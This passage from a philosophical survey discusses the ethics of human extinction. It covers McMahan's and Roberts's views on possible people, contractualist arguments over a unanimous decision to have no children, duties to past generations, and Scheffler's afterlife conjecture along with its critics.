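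A further outcome, D = (3, 4, 4, 2), shows how unusual this is. C and D contain the same four levels of well-being, but the second person has 2 and the fourth has 4 in C, while the second has 4 and the fourth has 2 in D. An impartial judge would call them equally good. But the first three people have a total of 11 in D, so D is better than A, while C is worse than A. Heights could not behave like this, because if two people are equally tall and one of them is taller than a third person, so is the other.

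On the conditional view, there is no reason to expect outcomes to be ordered like heights, because whose well-being counts depends on which outcomes we are comparing. Someone choosing among all four outcomes would have no difficulty, since none of the others is better than D. But Broome's objection assumes that outcomes have fixed places in a single ranking. Answering it this way means giving up that assumption, and many philosophers would rather give up neutrality.

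Frick's reply also makes the party easier to defend. It implies that the party is better than a future with children whenever it leaves the living even slightly better off, however wonderful the children's lives would have been. Frick does not welcome extinction, so he needs a reason against it that does not come from the well-being of future people, and he appeals to the final value of humanity itself.

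### McMahan on people who would never exist

McMahan thinks the reason does come from the people who would have lived. He argues for this in "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation", an unpublished 2024 paper that Roberts discusses in detail. The paper begins with Glover's drug, which is better for everyone alive. If taking it is bad anyway, McMahan reasons, it must be bad because of the people who could have had good lives and now never will. We must also think these people matter for their own sakes, not only because their happiness would have increased a total.

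This argument assumes that taking the drug is bad, so it can show people who agree what else they are committed to, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree. Even if taking the drug is bad, and not because it is bad for the living, it need not be bad because of possible people. The drug would also end music, science and every other human practice, and someone might regret losing these practices without thinking about the individuals who would have carried them on.

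McMahan argues from parity that if a miserable life harms a child, a good life benefits it. This argument does not depend on any judgement about extinction. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan argues that people who see no reason to create a happy child must explain either why coming into existence cannot be good for a person or why there is no reason to give people that kind of benefit.

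The argument needs a sense in which existence can be good for someone. McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, denies that existing can be *better* for someone than never existing, because never existing would then have to be worse for them, and there would be nobody for it to be worse for. But a life can be *good* for the person who lives it if the good in it outweighs the bad. McMahan can therefore accept that the party is worse for nobody and still say that it withholds an enormous number of benefits. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on a similar idea in Parfit's late work to argue that even moral theories built around individuals' claims can allow that a possible person has a claim to come into existence.

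McMahan supports the idea with a choice between two possible people. If we act, someone will exist who lives happily to 80. If we don't, a different person will exist who lives just as happily to 60. Acting seems better, although not acting would be worse for nobody. So we seem to have a reason to give a larger benefit of this kind rather than a smaller one. If so, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to give the larger benefit rather than none.

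### Roberts's loss distinction thesis

Roberts agrees with McMahan that people who never exist can matter for their own sakes, and gives her own example. Suppose Ana could live alone at a wellbeing level of 10. She could also bring Bo into existence and either exploit him, which would put her at 12 and him at 1, or share with him, which would put them both at 5. Living alone is no worse than exploiting Bo, even though Ana would be better off exploiting him and his life would be worth living. The explanation must be that exploiting Bo would leave him at 1 when he could have had 5. If Ana lives alone, Bo never exists, yet we have to consider him to see why her choice is acceptable.

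Roberts and McMahan disagree about which of a possible person's losses count. Under the loss distinction thesis, Bo's loss counts against the future in which Ana exploits him, because he exists in it. If humanity parties its way out, the people who would have had good lives never exist, so their loss does not count against that future.

Roberts holds that a gain matters when it reverses a loss that matters. Sparing the miserable child therefore counts in a future's favour, even though the child never exists to enjoy the relief. The happy child's loss still does not count, so McMahan's parity between the two children does not hold if the thesis is true.

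Roberts used to call the thesis "variabilism" and did not invent it to make extinction acceptable. She applied it to abortion, as she summarises in *Scholarship*. On this view, if a person begins to exist only when thinking begins, the loss from an early abortion has no moral significance because it prevents someone from ever existing, while the loss from a late abortion has full moral significance because the person already exists.

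The thesis, however, deals poorly with the woman who would not wait three months. Her child could not have existed without the defect, so it has lost nothing, unless she could have given that same child a better life in some other way. The child she would have had later has lost something but never exists, so nothing about either child counts against what she did. Roberts's general principle, the "existence condition", has the same result. Under it, one outcome is worse than another only if someone who exists in the worse outcome could have been better off.

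Anyone who thinks the woman should have waited therefore has a reason to reject the thesis, and that reason doesn't depend on any assumption about extinction. This helps McMahan, because Roberts's complaint was that he had assumed the thesis was false. But it doesn't quite establish his conclusion. Someone could reject the thesis and still say, in the spirit of Francis's response to Singer, that if the woman is going to have a child, it should be the one with the better life, but that this is no reason for her to have a child at all.

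### McMahan's dilemma

The reason to create happy people, if there is one, might be weak. In the 2024 comment, McMahan ranks four reasons, assuming equally large harms and benefits. The strongest is the reason not to harm someone who will exist anyway, followed closely by the reason not to create someone who would suffer the same harm. The reason to benefit someone who will exist anyway is weaker, and the reason to create someone who would enjoy the same benefit is weakest. This last reason is weaker than the third because not creating a person leaves nobody worse off, while withholding a benefit from an existing person leaves that person worse off.

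This softer asymmetry fits common opinion better than full parity does, but McMahan acknowledges that it has problems. Suppose that the bad things in a new life count twice as much as the good things. A life with 10 units of good and 6 of bad is worth living, yet it scores 10 − 12 = −2, so there is a reason not to create it. A life with 6 units of good and 10 of bad is not worth living, and it scores −14. Creating eight people with lives of the first kind would score −16, which is worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living. Philosophers call this a "Sadistic Conclusion". McMahan thinks his view may not imply it, but the weighting also affects Singer's verdict. The good in future people's lives, taken together, would have to be more than twice the bad, so it isn't enough that most of them would have lives worth living.

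McMahan ends the extinction paper with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a happy person is fairly weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe. The reason to have a better-off child instead of a worse-off one, as in the case of the woman who would not wait, is also weaker than they believe. If the reason to create a happy person is much stronger, it can explain why extinction would be so terrible, but it will also give people a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

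The burdens of pregnancy and parenthood might make the dilemma less severe, since a strong reason to do something need not be a duty if doing it demands a great deal. But those burdens are finite, and a good life is a very large benefit. If the reason to provide that benefit were nearly as strong as the reason to save an existing child, many couples who could comfortably raise another child would find it hard to justify not having one.

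Adding up weak reasons looks more promising. As on the Two-Tier View, even a reason with one per cent of the usual strength can prevail when enough lives are at stake. Humanity could then have an overwhelming reason to continue even if each couple had only a weak reason to have a child.

But a child may also have descendants. If a couple's child would be the first of a thousand happy people, the same arithmetic makes their reason to have the child as strong as the reason to give each of ten existing people a benefit as large as a whole good life. In a crowded world, the couple can answer that their descendants would mostly use room and resources that would otherwise go to other people's descendants. The partygoers cannot give this answer, because nobody else will have descendants. If weak reasons add up in this way, the last people able to have children would have a stronger reason to do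 so than anyone before them.

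## A unanimous decision to have no more children

Glover's drug and Singer's party both give living people something in return for the lost future. In a simpler case, everyone decides to have no children and gains only what they have chosen. Nobody pressures anyone else, and the decision infringes nobody's rights. The political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered this kind of extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) and concluded that it might be bad but would not be wrong.

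Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Finneron-Burns disagrees because she starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

### How contractualists test an act

To test an act, a contractualist imagines a general rule that permits it and looks for people with reasons to object. Suppose a rule lets people play loud music all night. Their neighbours can object that they need sleep. Music lovers would lose some fun under a ban, but they could not reasonably reject it, because going without sleep night after night is worse. The neighbours can therefore reasonably reject the rule that permits the music, so playing it is wrong.

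Scanlon counts only the objections of individuals, taken one at a time. If a new road would save each of ten thousand drivers a minute a day but destroy a farmer's home, the drivers cannot combine their objections to leaving the road unbuilt. Each driver's objection is compared separately with the farmer's, which is stronger because losing a home is worse than losing a minute a day.

An objection must also be personal: it must concern what the rule would do to the person who raises it. A loss of beauty in the universe is an impersonal reason, so it cannot justify rejecting a rule. Scanlon excludes such reasons because he thinks wronging people means treating them in a way we could not justify to them, and nobody owes a justification to beauty or to a sum of happiness. Impersonal values can still count indirectly. For example, a hiker who loves a canyon has a personal reason to object to flooding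 it.

### Four reasons against extinction

Finneron-Burns examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would bring pain or death to existing people, and it would cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

The lost lives do not count because nobody bears the loss. If everyone follows a rule that permits childlessness, the possible child never exists and so has no burden to complain about. This is McMahan's Complainant Requirement again, now supported by a theory of wrongness. Finneron-Burns adds, following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, that existence is a precondition for having interests rather than an interest itself. Someone who never exists therefore has no unmet needs, unlike someone who lacks water.

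The loss of civilisation fails as an objection for a different reason. A world without music or science may be poorer, but that is an impersonal reason. It would be personal only if someone had to go without music, for example. The last generation still has music, and nobody will exist after them to miss it. The last musicians might despair because nobody will play after they die, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that such despair would be widespread. But contractualists already count this despair as a psychological harm to living people.

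Pain, early death, grief and dread happen to someone, so they give people personal reasons to object. An extinction that involved them would usually be wrong, but no more wrong for being an extinction. In Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, the war that kills everyone has more victims than the war that kills 99 per cent, and each victim has a complaint. The billion years of history that would never happen add nothing to the wrong. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that killing everyone would be much worse has to explain the difference by how bad the outcome is.

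Finneron-Burns thinks the decision would not be wrong if everyone freely chose childlessness and was content with it, because nobody would suffer either kind of harm and no personal objection would remain. The decision might still be bad, since contractualism is a theory of wrongness and does not rank outcomes. A person could agree with Sidgwick about how much happiness would be lost and still accept her conclusion.

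Scanlon's theory excludes impersonal reasons, which are the main reasons against a painless end, so it is fair to suspect that the answer is settled in advance. But the theory covers only the part of morality concerned with what people owe to one another, and "not wrong" here means roughly "wrongs nobody". Destroying a canyon that nobody will ever visit may wrong no one and still be open to moral criticism. Similarly, someone can accept that the last generation would wrong nobody and still think it would be shallow or wasteful.

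### What consent changes

Suppose that someone secretly and painlessly sterilises the whole population. By luck nobody had wanted children, so nobody is ever disappointed and history goes exactly as it would have after a unanimous decision. This is still wrong under the contractualist test, because everyone has a strong reason to reject a rule that lets a stranger decide for them whether they can have children, even if they never find out. Losing control over their own bodies gives them a personal reason to object, even when it causes no pain or distress.

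In another variation, the living have one more generation of children but arrange for those children to be infertile. The children then become the last generation in their parents' place, without having agreed to it. If the same children would have been born anyway, their complaint is simple, because they have lost a choice their parents had. But the parents might say that they would otherwise have had no children. If so, the infertile children exist only because of the plan, and it has not made any of them worse off.

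Contractualists can give an answer that someone who counts only changes for the worse cannot. In an earlier paper that Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, Finneron-Burns argued that objections can belong to a "standpoint", a cluster of characteristics and interests that a person might have. Being infertile by other people's design, in a world with no younger generation, is one such standpoint, and whoever occupies it can object to the rule that allowed it. She does not think people who are never born can object in this way, because she denies that existence is an interest that can belong to a standpoint. The children's objection may still not be decisive, because if they are glad to be alive and would otherwise never have lived, they are objecting to the rule that gave them lives they value.

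Suppose everyone agrees except one woman, who wants a child. Sterilising her would be wrong however many people wanted humanity to end, because their preferences cannot be added together to outweigh hers. But she may also want her child to have classmates and eventually a family, which requires other people to have children too. Her disappointment gives her a personal reason to object if they refuse, but another woman's reason not to bear a child she does not want is surely stronger. The others may therefore refuse, and if humanity then dies out, nobody has wronged the dissenter, although she never consented to its end.

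So the contractualist verdict does not strictly require unanimity, even if many people dissent. People need consent to interfere with someone else's body, but not to remain childless. If billions of people too old to have children longed for humanity to continue, and the few thousand who were still fertile refused to have children, a contractualist would weigh each old person's longing separately against each refusal. A utilitarian would add the longings together and might reach the opposite conclusion.

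A real vote would also leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen. Adults cannot agree to sterilisation on their behalf. The adults could stop having children themselves and let the young decide once they have grown up, so a unanimous decision would take almost twenty years. But even before it could decide, a baby born just before the adults stopped would be affected, because it would grow up with nobody younger to play with. If that baby's generation also stayed childless, its youngest members would reach eighty with no one younger to nurse them. They could not reasonably demand that unwilling adults bear children to prevent this, but they could reasonably reject a rule that let the adults stop having children without providing for those who would grow old last.

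### Whether possible people have claims

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree that pain and trauma would make extinction wrong, but they deny that contractualists have to ignore the lives that would be lost. They first consider Rahul Kumar's point that we can wrong people without harming them, as a drunk driver does by narrowly missing a pedestrian. Perhaps, then, we can wrong possible people without burdening them. Finneron-Burns can answer that the driver ignored the pedestrian's interests, while someone who never exists has none.

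The other argument treats never existing as equivalent to a life at level zero, one that is neither good nor bad. A person who would have been happy is then worse off for not existing, and has as strong a complaint as someone whose good life we have reduced to that level. Beard and Kaczmarek object that almost any rule affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so there would always be people with this complaint, and hardly any rule would be acceptable.

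Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument begins with an idea they share with McMahan, that a good life can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. They argue that Finneron-Burns considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. Usually this difference does not matter, because someone who misses a benefit ends up worse off than they could have been. A person can miss a benefit without being worse off only when our choice determines who will exist. They think a contractualist could then count the missed benefit as grounds for rejecting a rule, because the person would be alive and glad to be alive in the other outcome, and could object from that standpoint.

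They respond to Weinberg that nobody has an interest in bare existence, and that what matters to people is the kind of life they have. A miserable child can complain of being brought into existence even though, on Weinberg's account, existence is not among the child's interests, so a claim cannot be ruled out just because it concerns existence. Finneron-Burns could reply that the miserable child at least exists to complain. The disagreement would then be about whether a complaint needs someone to make it in the outcome we actually choose, which is close to the disagreement between McMahan and Roberts.

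Finneron-Burns also objects that if possible people could complain about not being created, and their complaints were strong enough, almost everything we do would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the complaints need not be so strong, because contractualists can give priority to benefits that make existing people better off and less weight to the benefit of coming into existence. They do not claim to have refuted her, since they think a contractualist may deny that possible people have claims, but need not.

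However, admitting these claims may make little difference to the unanimous decision, because contractualists do not add claims together. Suppose an unwanted pregnancy and the years of parenthood that follow are a burden of 10, and a good life is a benefit of 60. If the claim to exist has a tenth of the normal weight, it counts for 6 and is outweighed by the burden. This holds even for a billion possible people, because each one's claim is compared separately with the burden on their would-be parent.

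If the claim has a fifth of the normal weight, it counts for 12 and outweighs the burden of having a child. But it would also outweigh an equal burden on anyone in today's crowded world, because a possible child's claim is no stronger when humanity is about to end. On this way of comparing claims, any weight that produces a duty to prevent extinction also produces an everyday duty to have children. McMahan faced a similar dilemma, but he could add up many weak reasons. Beard and Kaczmarek could avoid it by pooling claims, but only if they dropped one of the two restrictions that define Scanlon's theory.

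Claims to exist could matter more when having children would require very little sacrifice from the living. Some of Singer's partygoers might have been happy to become parents and might decide against it only for a little extra comfort. Even a weak claim to exist could outweigh that comfort. The people in Finneron-Burns's case may have much more serious reasons for not wanting children.

### Whether the living owe it to the dead to continue

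Kaczmarek and Beard argued in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the forebears "who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity". Their argument avoids the dispute over whether people who never exist can have complaints, because the dead did exist. It also makes the agreement of the living less important, since they cannot waive a complaint that belongs to the dead.

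The argument relies on a story about a liver transplant. Jeff will die without one, and Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his own liver, although this will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting what Michael gave up. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise this into what they call the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will allow another person to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, the beneficiary wrongs the person who made the sacrifice. On this account, if people alive today end humanity, they wrong those who died for later generations by making their deaths less worthwhile.

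Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that people can betray a trust only if they have agreed to it, and that we have agreed to nothing with our ancestors. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, she thinks they would not betray her by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard say in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray her, but may be justified in doing so. On their view, people who make sacrifices trust others to respond to moral reasons, and this kind of trust requires no agreement. They think the neighbours' act is wrong in one respect because it disregards the reasons created by the gift, not because it goes against her wishes.

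Suppose a campaigner went to prison so that women could decide for themselves whether to have children. If a generation of women then freely decides against it, they seem to have used that freedom exactly as she intended. Yet the Unfinished Business Account, which sets her wishes aside, has the strange implication that they have wronged her if more good could have come of her sacrifice. Her complaint then seems to depend on how much good the world has lost, so a contractualist may suspect that it is an impersonal reason presented as a personal one.

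Finneron-Burns also finds it unclear what it means to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice. She looks for a point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile, since people who died fighting a tyranny or a disease have already benefited several generations, including the childless one. Jeff got only four months from Michael's gift, whereas the last generation might enjoy eighty years of peace and good health. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that there is no such point. They argue that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, and that it is always better if it does.

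That answer makes the account harder to limit. If more beneficiaries always make a sacrifice more worthwhile, we have reason not only to keep humanity going but also to make each generation larger, and no generation could ever finish the business it inherited. Kaczmarek and Beard avoid the most extreme demands by making the strength of the duty depend on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the duty fits with burdens we are already inclined to accept.

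Finneron-Burns's remaining objection is about who would receive the benefits that extinction wastes. In the transplant story, it is Jeff. In the case of extinction, it could be humanity as a whole or future people. She thinks humanity as a whole could benefit only by lasting longer. Kaczmarek and Beard think humanity's value is richer than that, and cite Frick's account of it, but they are more sympathetic to the idea that the beneficiaries are future people. Finneron-Burns says this assumes what they need to prove, that existence can benefit someone.

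They admit the assumption but call it modest. A person can believe that a good life is good for whoever lives it and still deny that anyone does wrong by not creating that life. In their argument, only the dead have a complaint. They also appeal to gratitude. During the Cold War, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov disobeyed orders and helped to prevent the firing of nuclear weapons. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they cannot be better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet it seems right for them to be grateful. This gives some support to the idea that existence can be a benefit, although people might also admire the two men's courage or be grateful on behalf of parents and grandparents who would have died.

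The limits on the duty cause more trouble for Kaczmarek and Beard than the charge of circularity does. They hold that nobody has to accept a greater sacrifice than the one their benefactor made. A soldier who died gave up more than a parent usually does, so this limit would excuse few people from having children. But they also say that a duty to the past should be decisive only if it broadly matches our long-term interests and is "consistent with our conception of the good life". When everyone has freely decided against children, having them would conflict with almost everyone's conception of a good life. The duty could then count against the decision without making it wrong overall. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's description of humanity's unanimous decision to end itself as a "heinous act".

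A duty to the dead would also conflict with living people's control over their own bodies. Michael's gift did not entitle him to make Jeff have another operation, and it is hard to see why the sacrifices of strangers long ago would entitle them to make anyone go through a pregnancy. The dead may have a stronger case against people who would gladly have had children but chose not to for the sake of something trivial.

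Finneron-Burns has continued to work on the question. *What We Owe to Future People* (2024), her book, uses the contractualist method to ask, among other things, whether we should allow humans to become extinct. In "Humanity", an article for *The Monist*, she cites her 2017 paper without retracting its verdict. The University of Western Ontario lists a current project in which she asks whether causing or allowing extinction would be bad or wrong, and whether we owe it to our ancestors to preserve the species.

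The Monist article defines humanity as more than the people who belong to it at any one time, so what is good for humanity can be bad for individuals. For example, severe cuts in consumption might reduce the risk of extinction from climate change but make living people suffer. The article leaves open whether the value of humanity could ever outweigh that suffering.

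## Scheffler's infertile world, and whether a last generation could be fulfilled

Samuel Scheffler gives reasons to doubt that the last people would have much to be content about, although philosophers who imagine a painless end usually stipulate that they are content. His lectures *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012) borrow the setting of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody can conceive and the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives that other people will go on living after we die. The lectures were published in 2013 in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, with comments by other philosophers.

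Scheffler starts with an asteroid that will destroy the Earth thirty days after your own death. Most people would find this horrifying, but perhaps only because their friends and children would die early. He then imagines an infertile world, where nobody dies early and the only difference from our own situation is that nobody new will be born. Even if robots could care for the youngest people in their old age, he thinks people would still see the infertility as a catastrophe.

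James imagined that they would sink into a listless depression. In the novel, suicides increase, people lavish attention on dolls and pets, and the British government opens porn shops because even sex has lost its appeal. Theo Faron, an Oxford don, keeps trying to enjoy books, music and wine but rarely succeeds. Scheffler finds this broadly believable, though he grants that a novelist's guesses have no special authority. But according to *If there is no afterlife does anything matter*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, Theo is already bored and numb before the infertility begins, and he recovers because he falls in love.

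### What would lose its point

Scheffler's main claim, which he calls the "afterlife conjecture", is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them, and stop caring how they went.

Some activities would suffer because their goals are far in the future. A cancer researcher may not expect to see a cure, but carries on because others will finish the work and millions will benefit. Without later generations, there would be less time to find the cure and fewer people to use it. But a cure found thirty years after births stopped would still help the youngest people for another fifty. A few long projects would even become easier. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, mentions saving the African rhino from human beings, a task that would then have a clear end in sight.

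Other activities would suffer because they are part of something meant to continue. People keep up traditions partly so that what they value will outlive them, and the last people to keep them up would know that it would not. Artists and scholars often work with a later audience in mind.

Scheffler's boldest suggestion is that even pleasures that seem to need no future, such as reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal, might be less rewarding for a last generation. We think of these pleasures as parts of a good human life, and our idea of a good life may assume that each life has a place in a chain of generations. Scheffler is more tentative about this suggestion, and the conjecture doesn't depend on it.

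He also allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would still matter, perhaps more than before, although the outside interests that friends usually share might fade. Games are harder to judge. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square is already pointless, so the end of humanity cannot make it pointless. But games appeal partly because they offer a rest from things that really matter, and people with few such things might no longer need the rest.

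### Why it is not enough to stipulate contentment

A defender of the painless end could reply that the conjecture is only a forecast. Thought experiments can stipulate that nobody despairs, as Glover's does when it makes people too happy to mind being childless. Whether this reply works depends on which of three claims is true. Scheffler distinguishes them as follows:

- **Attitudinal dependence:** many things matter to us only while we are confident that others will live after us.
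- **Evaluative dependence:** many things are valuable only if others will in fact live after us.
- **Justificatory dependence:** we have good reason to care about many things only if others will in fact live after us.

The stipulation works if only the first claim is true, because a different psychology would solve the problem, but not if either of the others is true. A playwright in the last generation might be delighted with her new play, but if the evaluative claim is true, the play could still be worth much less than she thinks.

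Scheffler argues directly only for the attitudinal claim, but he thinks most of us tacitly accept all three. Suppose our work no longer matters to us because humanity has no future. An all-powerful being offers either to restore that future or to give us a drug that makes us falsely believe in it. Scheffler expects us to prefer the restored future, because with the drug our work would only seem to matter. He allows that we could be wrong about this. He thinks projects such as cancer research really would lose value, but he is less sure about intellectual work.

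The infertile world also differs from a unanimous decision to have no children, because James's characters lose a future they wanted. People who agree to be the last generation may have thought about what will happen to their traditions and decided that they can accept it, which makes despair much less likely. But some projects would be useless even if everyone chose the end, such as research that could only benefit people two centuries from now.

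Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, gives four kinds of reasons for caring about the future. Reasons of interest come from the damage that humanity's end would do to our own pursuits, and reasons of love come from our love of humanity. Reasons of valuation arise because people who value something, such as music, want it to survive, which requires future people. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations depend on us for their existence, while much of what we do depends on them for its point. In a critical review of the book, Greaves explains that Scheffler finds the broadly utilitarian account of our concern for the future inadequate mainly as an explanation of what motivates us, because it relies on sympathy and moral duty.

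All four kinds of reasons start from attachments that people already have. People like us love humanity and its music now, so the reasons give us good grounds for refusing Glover's drug, even if we know we would be happy afterwards. They would have much less force for a generation that had never cared about humanity's future. Reasons of interest would also disappear if the last generation lost nothing by being last.

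### Wolf and Frankfurt on what would still matter

The philosopher Susan Wolf, one of the commentators in Scheffler's book, asks how people *ought* to react to the news. In *Death and the Afterlife*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John Cottingham reports that Wolf expects people to be disoriented at first but sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. Wolf's case is strongest for helping, because a person with a broken leg needs a doctor as much in humanity's last century as in any other.

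Another commentator, Harry Frankfurt, thinks whatever we value for its own sake could keep its value. An artist might find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting or string quartet, even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. Altshuler replies that valuing a thing is different from valuing the work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, before anyone can discover it, and asks whether Frankfurt would still write his reply to Scheffler. Altshuler suspects most of us would not. We might still think philosophy is good in itself but be unable to make ourselves write any. He also thinks an achievement is incomplete without an audience.

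A writer on the island has neither living nor future readers, whereas the last generation would begin with an audience of billions. Altshuler recognises this, and suggests that we need later audiences because only lasting approval shows that a work is good and not merely fashionable. Lacking that evidence would be a real loss for the last composers, although composers today do not live to see it either.

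In *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, Timmerman tests Scheffler's view with Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organisers allow no photographs. Before she finishes, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less. Scheffler could answer that the tradition of sculpture is about to die out. That gives Alice something to mourn, but it doesn't seem to make the exhibition less worthwhile.

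Timmerman also argues that people could make up for what they lost. He thinks most people's work mainly benefits those already alive, and that fighting poverty, for example, would be as worthwhile as ever. There would also be new projects, such as counselling people in despair or giving civilisation a good ending, which Johansson has written about. And people could stop making sacrifices for later generations, as in Singer's party. Suppose a young scientist expects a life worth 100, with 30 of that from her research, and the infertility makes the research almost worthless. If she turns to relief work that adds 35, her life is worth 105, so being in the last generation has not been bad for her overall.

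Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, gives a reason to be less confident about this. Metz thinks our attachment to humanity's future matters more for meaning than any contribution we make to it. Even if few people work for later generations, many more may be attached to the idea that there will be some.

The scientist could have taken up relief work even without the infertility. Timmerman thinks this makes no difference, and compares her to the Griswolds, a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they are due to go. They fill their time with bicycle tours and palaces, and have a better holiday than the one they planned. The fire was good for them because they would not otherwise have taken the better holiday, though it was always available. This seems right about people who learn that they are infertile. The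 comparison offers less support to people who are deciding whether to be the last generation, because they can choose the relief work and have children as well.

Timmerman concedes that compensation would also become harder to find as the population shrank. Teachers and children's doctors would run out of work within about two decades. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning could survive in Scheffler's scenarios. Even so, the last people could be desperately lonely, so fulfillment is more plausible for a generation of several billion than for the last thousand people.

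### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, objects that Scheffler's view may imply that nobody has ever had a worthwhile life. Johnston observes that some human futures would not give our efforts a point. If later people did nothing but take part in reality shows, he would find that at least as demoralising as extinction. Scheffler therefore seems to need a stronger principle, that people can live lives rich in value only if some later people do too.

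The last generation has no successors, so by this principle its members do not live lives rich in value. The generation before them is succeeded only by the last, so its members don't either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first human beings. Humanity is certain to die out eventually, so no human life has ever been rich in value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on money from the next. The scheme could work only if the supply of new people never ended.

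We already know that humanity will end, and most of us carry on regardless. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks this is funny because the end is billions of years away. We can stay calm as long as we expect humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us. Scheffler isn't sure we have a reason to feel this way, and suspects that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

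Handfield, in *A good exit*, likewise assumes that our projects need successors for a substantial but finite period. His model of well-being shows how Scheffler could avoid Johnston's conclusion. Each generation's well-being is the sum of its "private" goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and its "shared" goods, which it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. Suppose the private goods are worth 7 to each person, and each of the next three generations adds 1. People with at least three generations after them then have 10, while people in the last generation have 7. Because the last generation loses only some of the value, the reasoning that moves back through every earlier generation cannot begin.

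Johnston's examples suggest that the private goods might include the joys of eating, conversation, games, music, lovemaking and raising children, none of which depend on later generations to be worthwhile. The last generation could have all of these except raising children. Johnston thinks a "joyful thankfulness" for everything good that human lives have contained might even sustain the last people, though the looming horror would mute it. A painless end would involve less horror, so it would mute the thankfulness less.

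### Contentment from a drug, or from changed wants

Johnston thinks joy is legitimate when it is a proper response to the thing enjoyed. Glover's description of his drug fits two kinds of happiness. One version of the drug might lift people out of depression, so that they enjoyed a concert as much as it deserved and still grieved when a friend died. Another might keep them cheerful whatever happened. People who took the first could be fulfilled if their lives contained enough worth enjoying, whereas those who took the second would feel fulfilled even if their lives contained almost nothing good.

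Wolf and Scheffler would probably disagree about the first version as well. If despair at being the last generation is a mistake, a drug that cures it helps people see their situation more accurately. But if most of their pursuits really have lost their value, the drug hides this from them. It could do so without giving them any false beliefs, because they could know that nobody will come after them and still not feel how much that matters.

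People who expect the drug to make them content may still have reason to regret taking it. Timmerman discusses an example of McMahan's in which a twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years and a happy life, but it would erase her memory and radically change her personality and values. Timmerman thinks she could reasonably be sorry about this future even if the treatment were good for her, because she would lose things she had expected and that are central to who she is now. A woman who has always planned to have children might feel the same about Glover's drug, which wouldn't erase her memory but would make her happy with a life she does not now want.

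Nobody would have to go through this if people's wants changed slowly. Suppose that over several generations, fewer people want children or begin projects that take centuries, until one generation grows up expecting to be the last. Its members would have no plans for the end to ruin. Scheffler doubts that it would help people to have always known they were the last. He thinks they would lack confidence in the value of their activities from the start.

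Altshuler's criticism of another of Scheffler's arguments makes this less certain. Scheffler notes that we stay fairly calm about the death of everyone now alive, although we would see the infertility as a catastrophe. He infers that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. Altshuler replies that this compares an end we have always expected with one that comes as a shock. Knowing that we will die doesn't undermine our projects because we chose them as mortals. If immortal beings who had planned to record the death of every star learned that they would die in a few decades, most of their projects would collapse too. People who had always expected humanity to end might choose projects that suited a short future.

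But Altshuler does not think the adjustment would be easy, because one of the main ways we have adapted to mortality is by passing our work on to later generations, which the last people could not do.

A last generation might also want less worthwhile things. If one last generation wanted friendship, knowledge and music, and another wanted only to be comfortable, it would be odd to call them equally fulfilled, even if both got everything they wanted. How their wants changed matters too. People who gradually found other things they would rather do than raise children are in a better position than people whose rulers taught them from birth to think parenthood disgusting.

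Timmerman gives a second ground for regret, which does not depend on anyone's life going worse. He imagines overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will soon appear on a distant planet and flourish there for hundreds of millions of years. Then astronomers discover that a black hole will destroy the planet before this happens. Nobody on Earth is worse off, but Timmerman thinks we should be sorry, because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. A last generation could mourn the human future for the same reason. But if this regret depended entirely on disappointed expectations, people who had always known about the black hole would have nothing to be sorry about, which seems wrong.

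### Why each generation has a reason to put off the end

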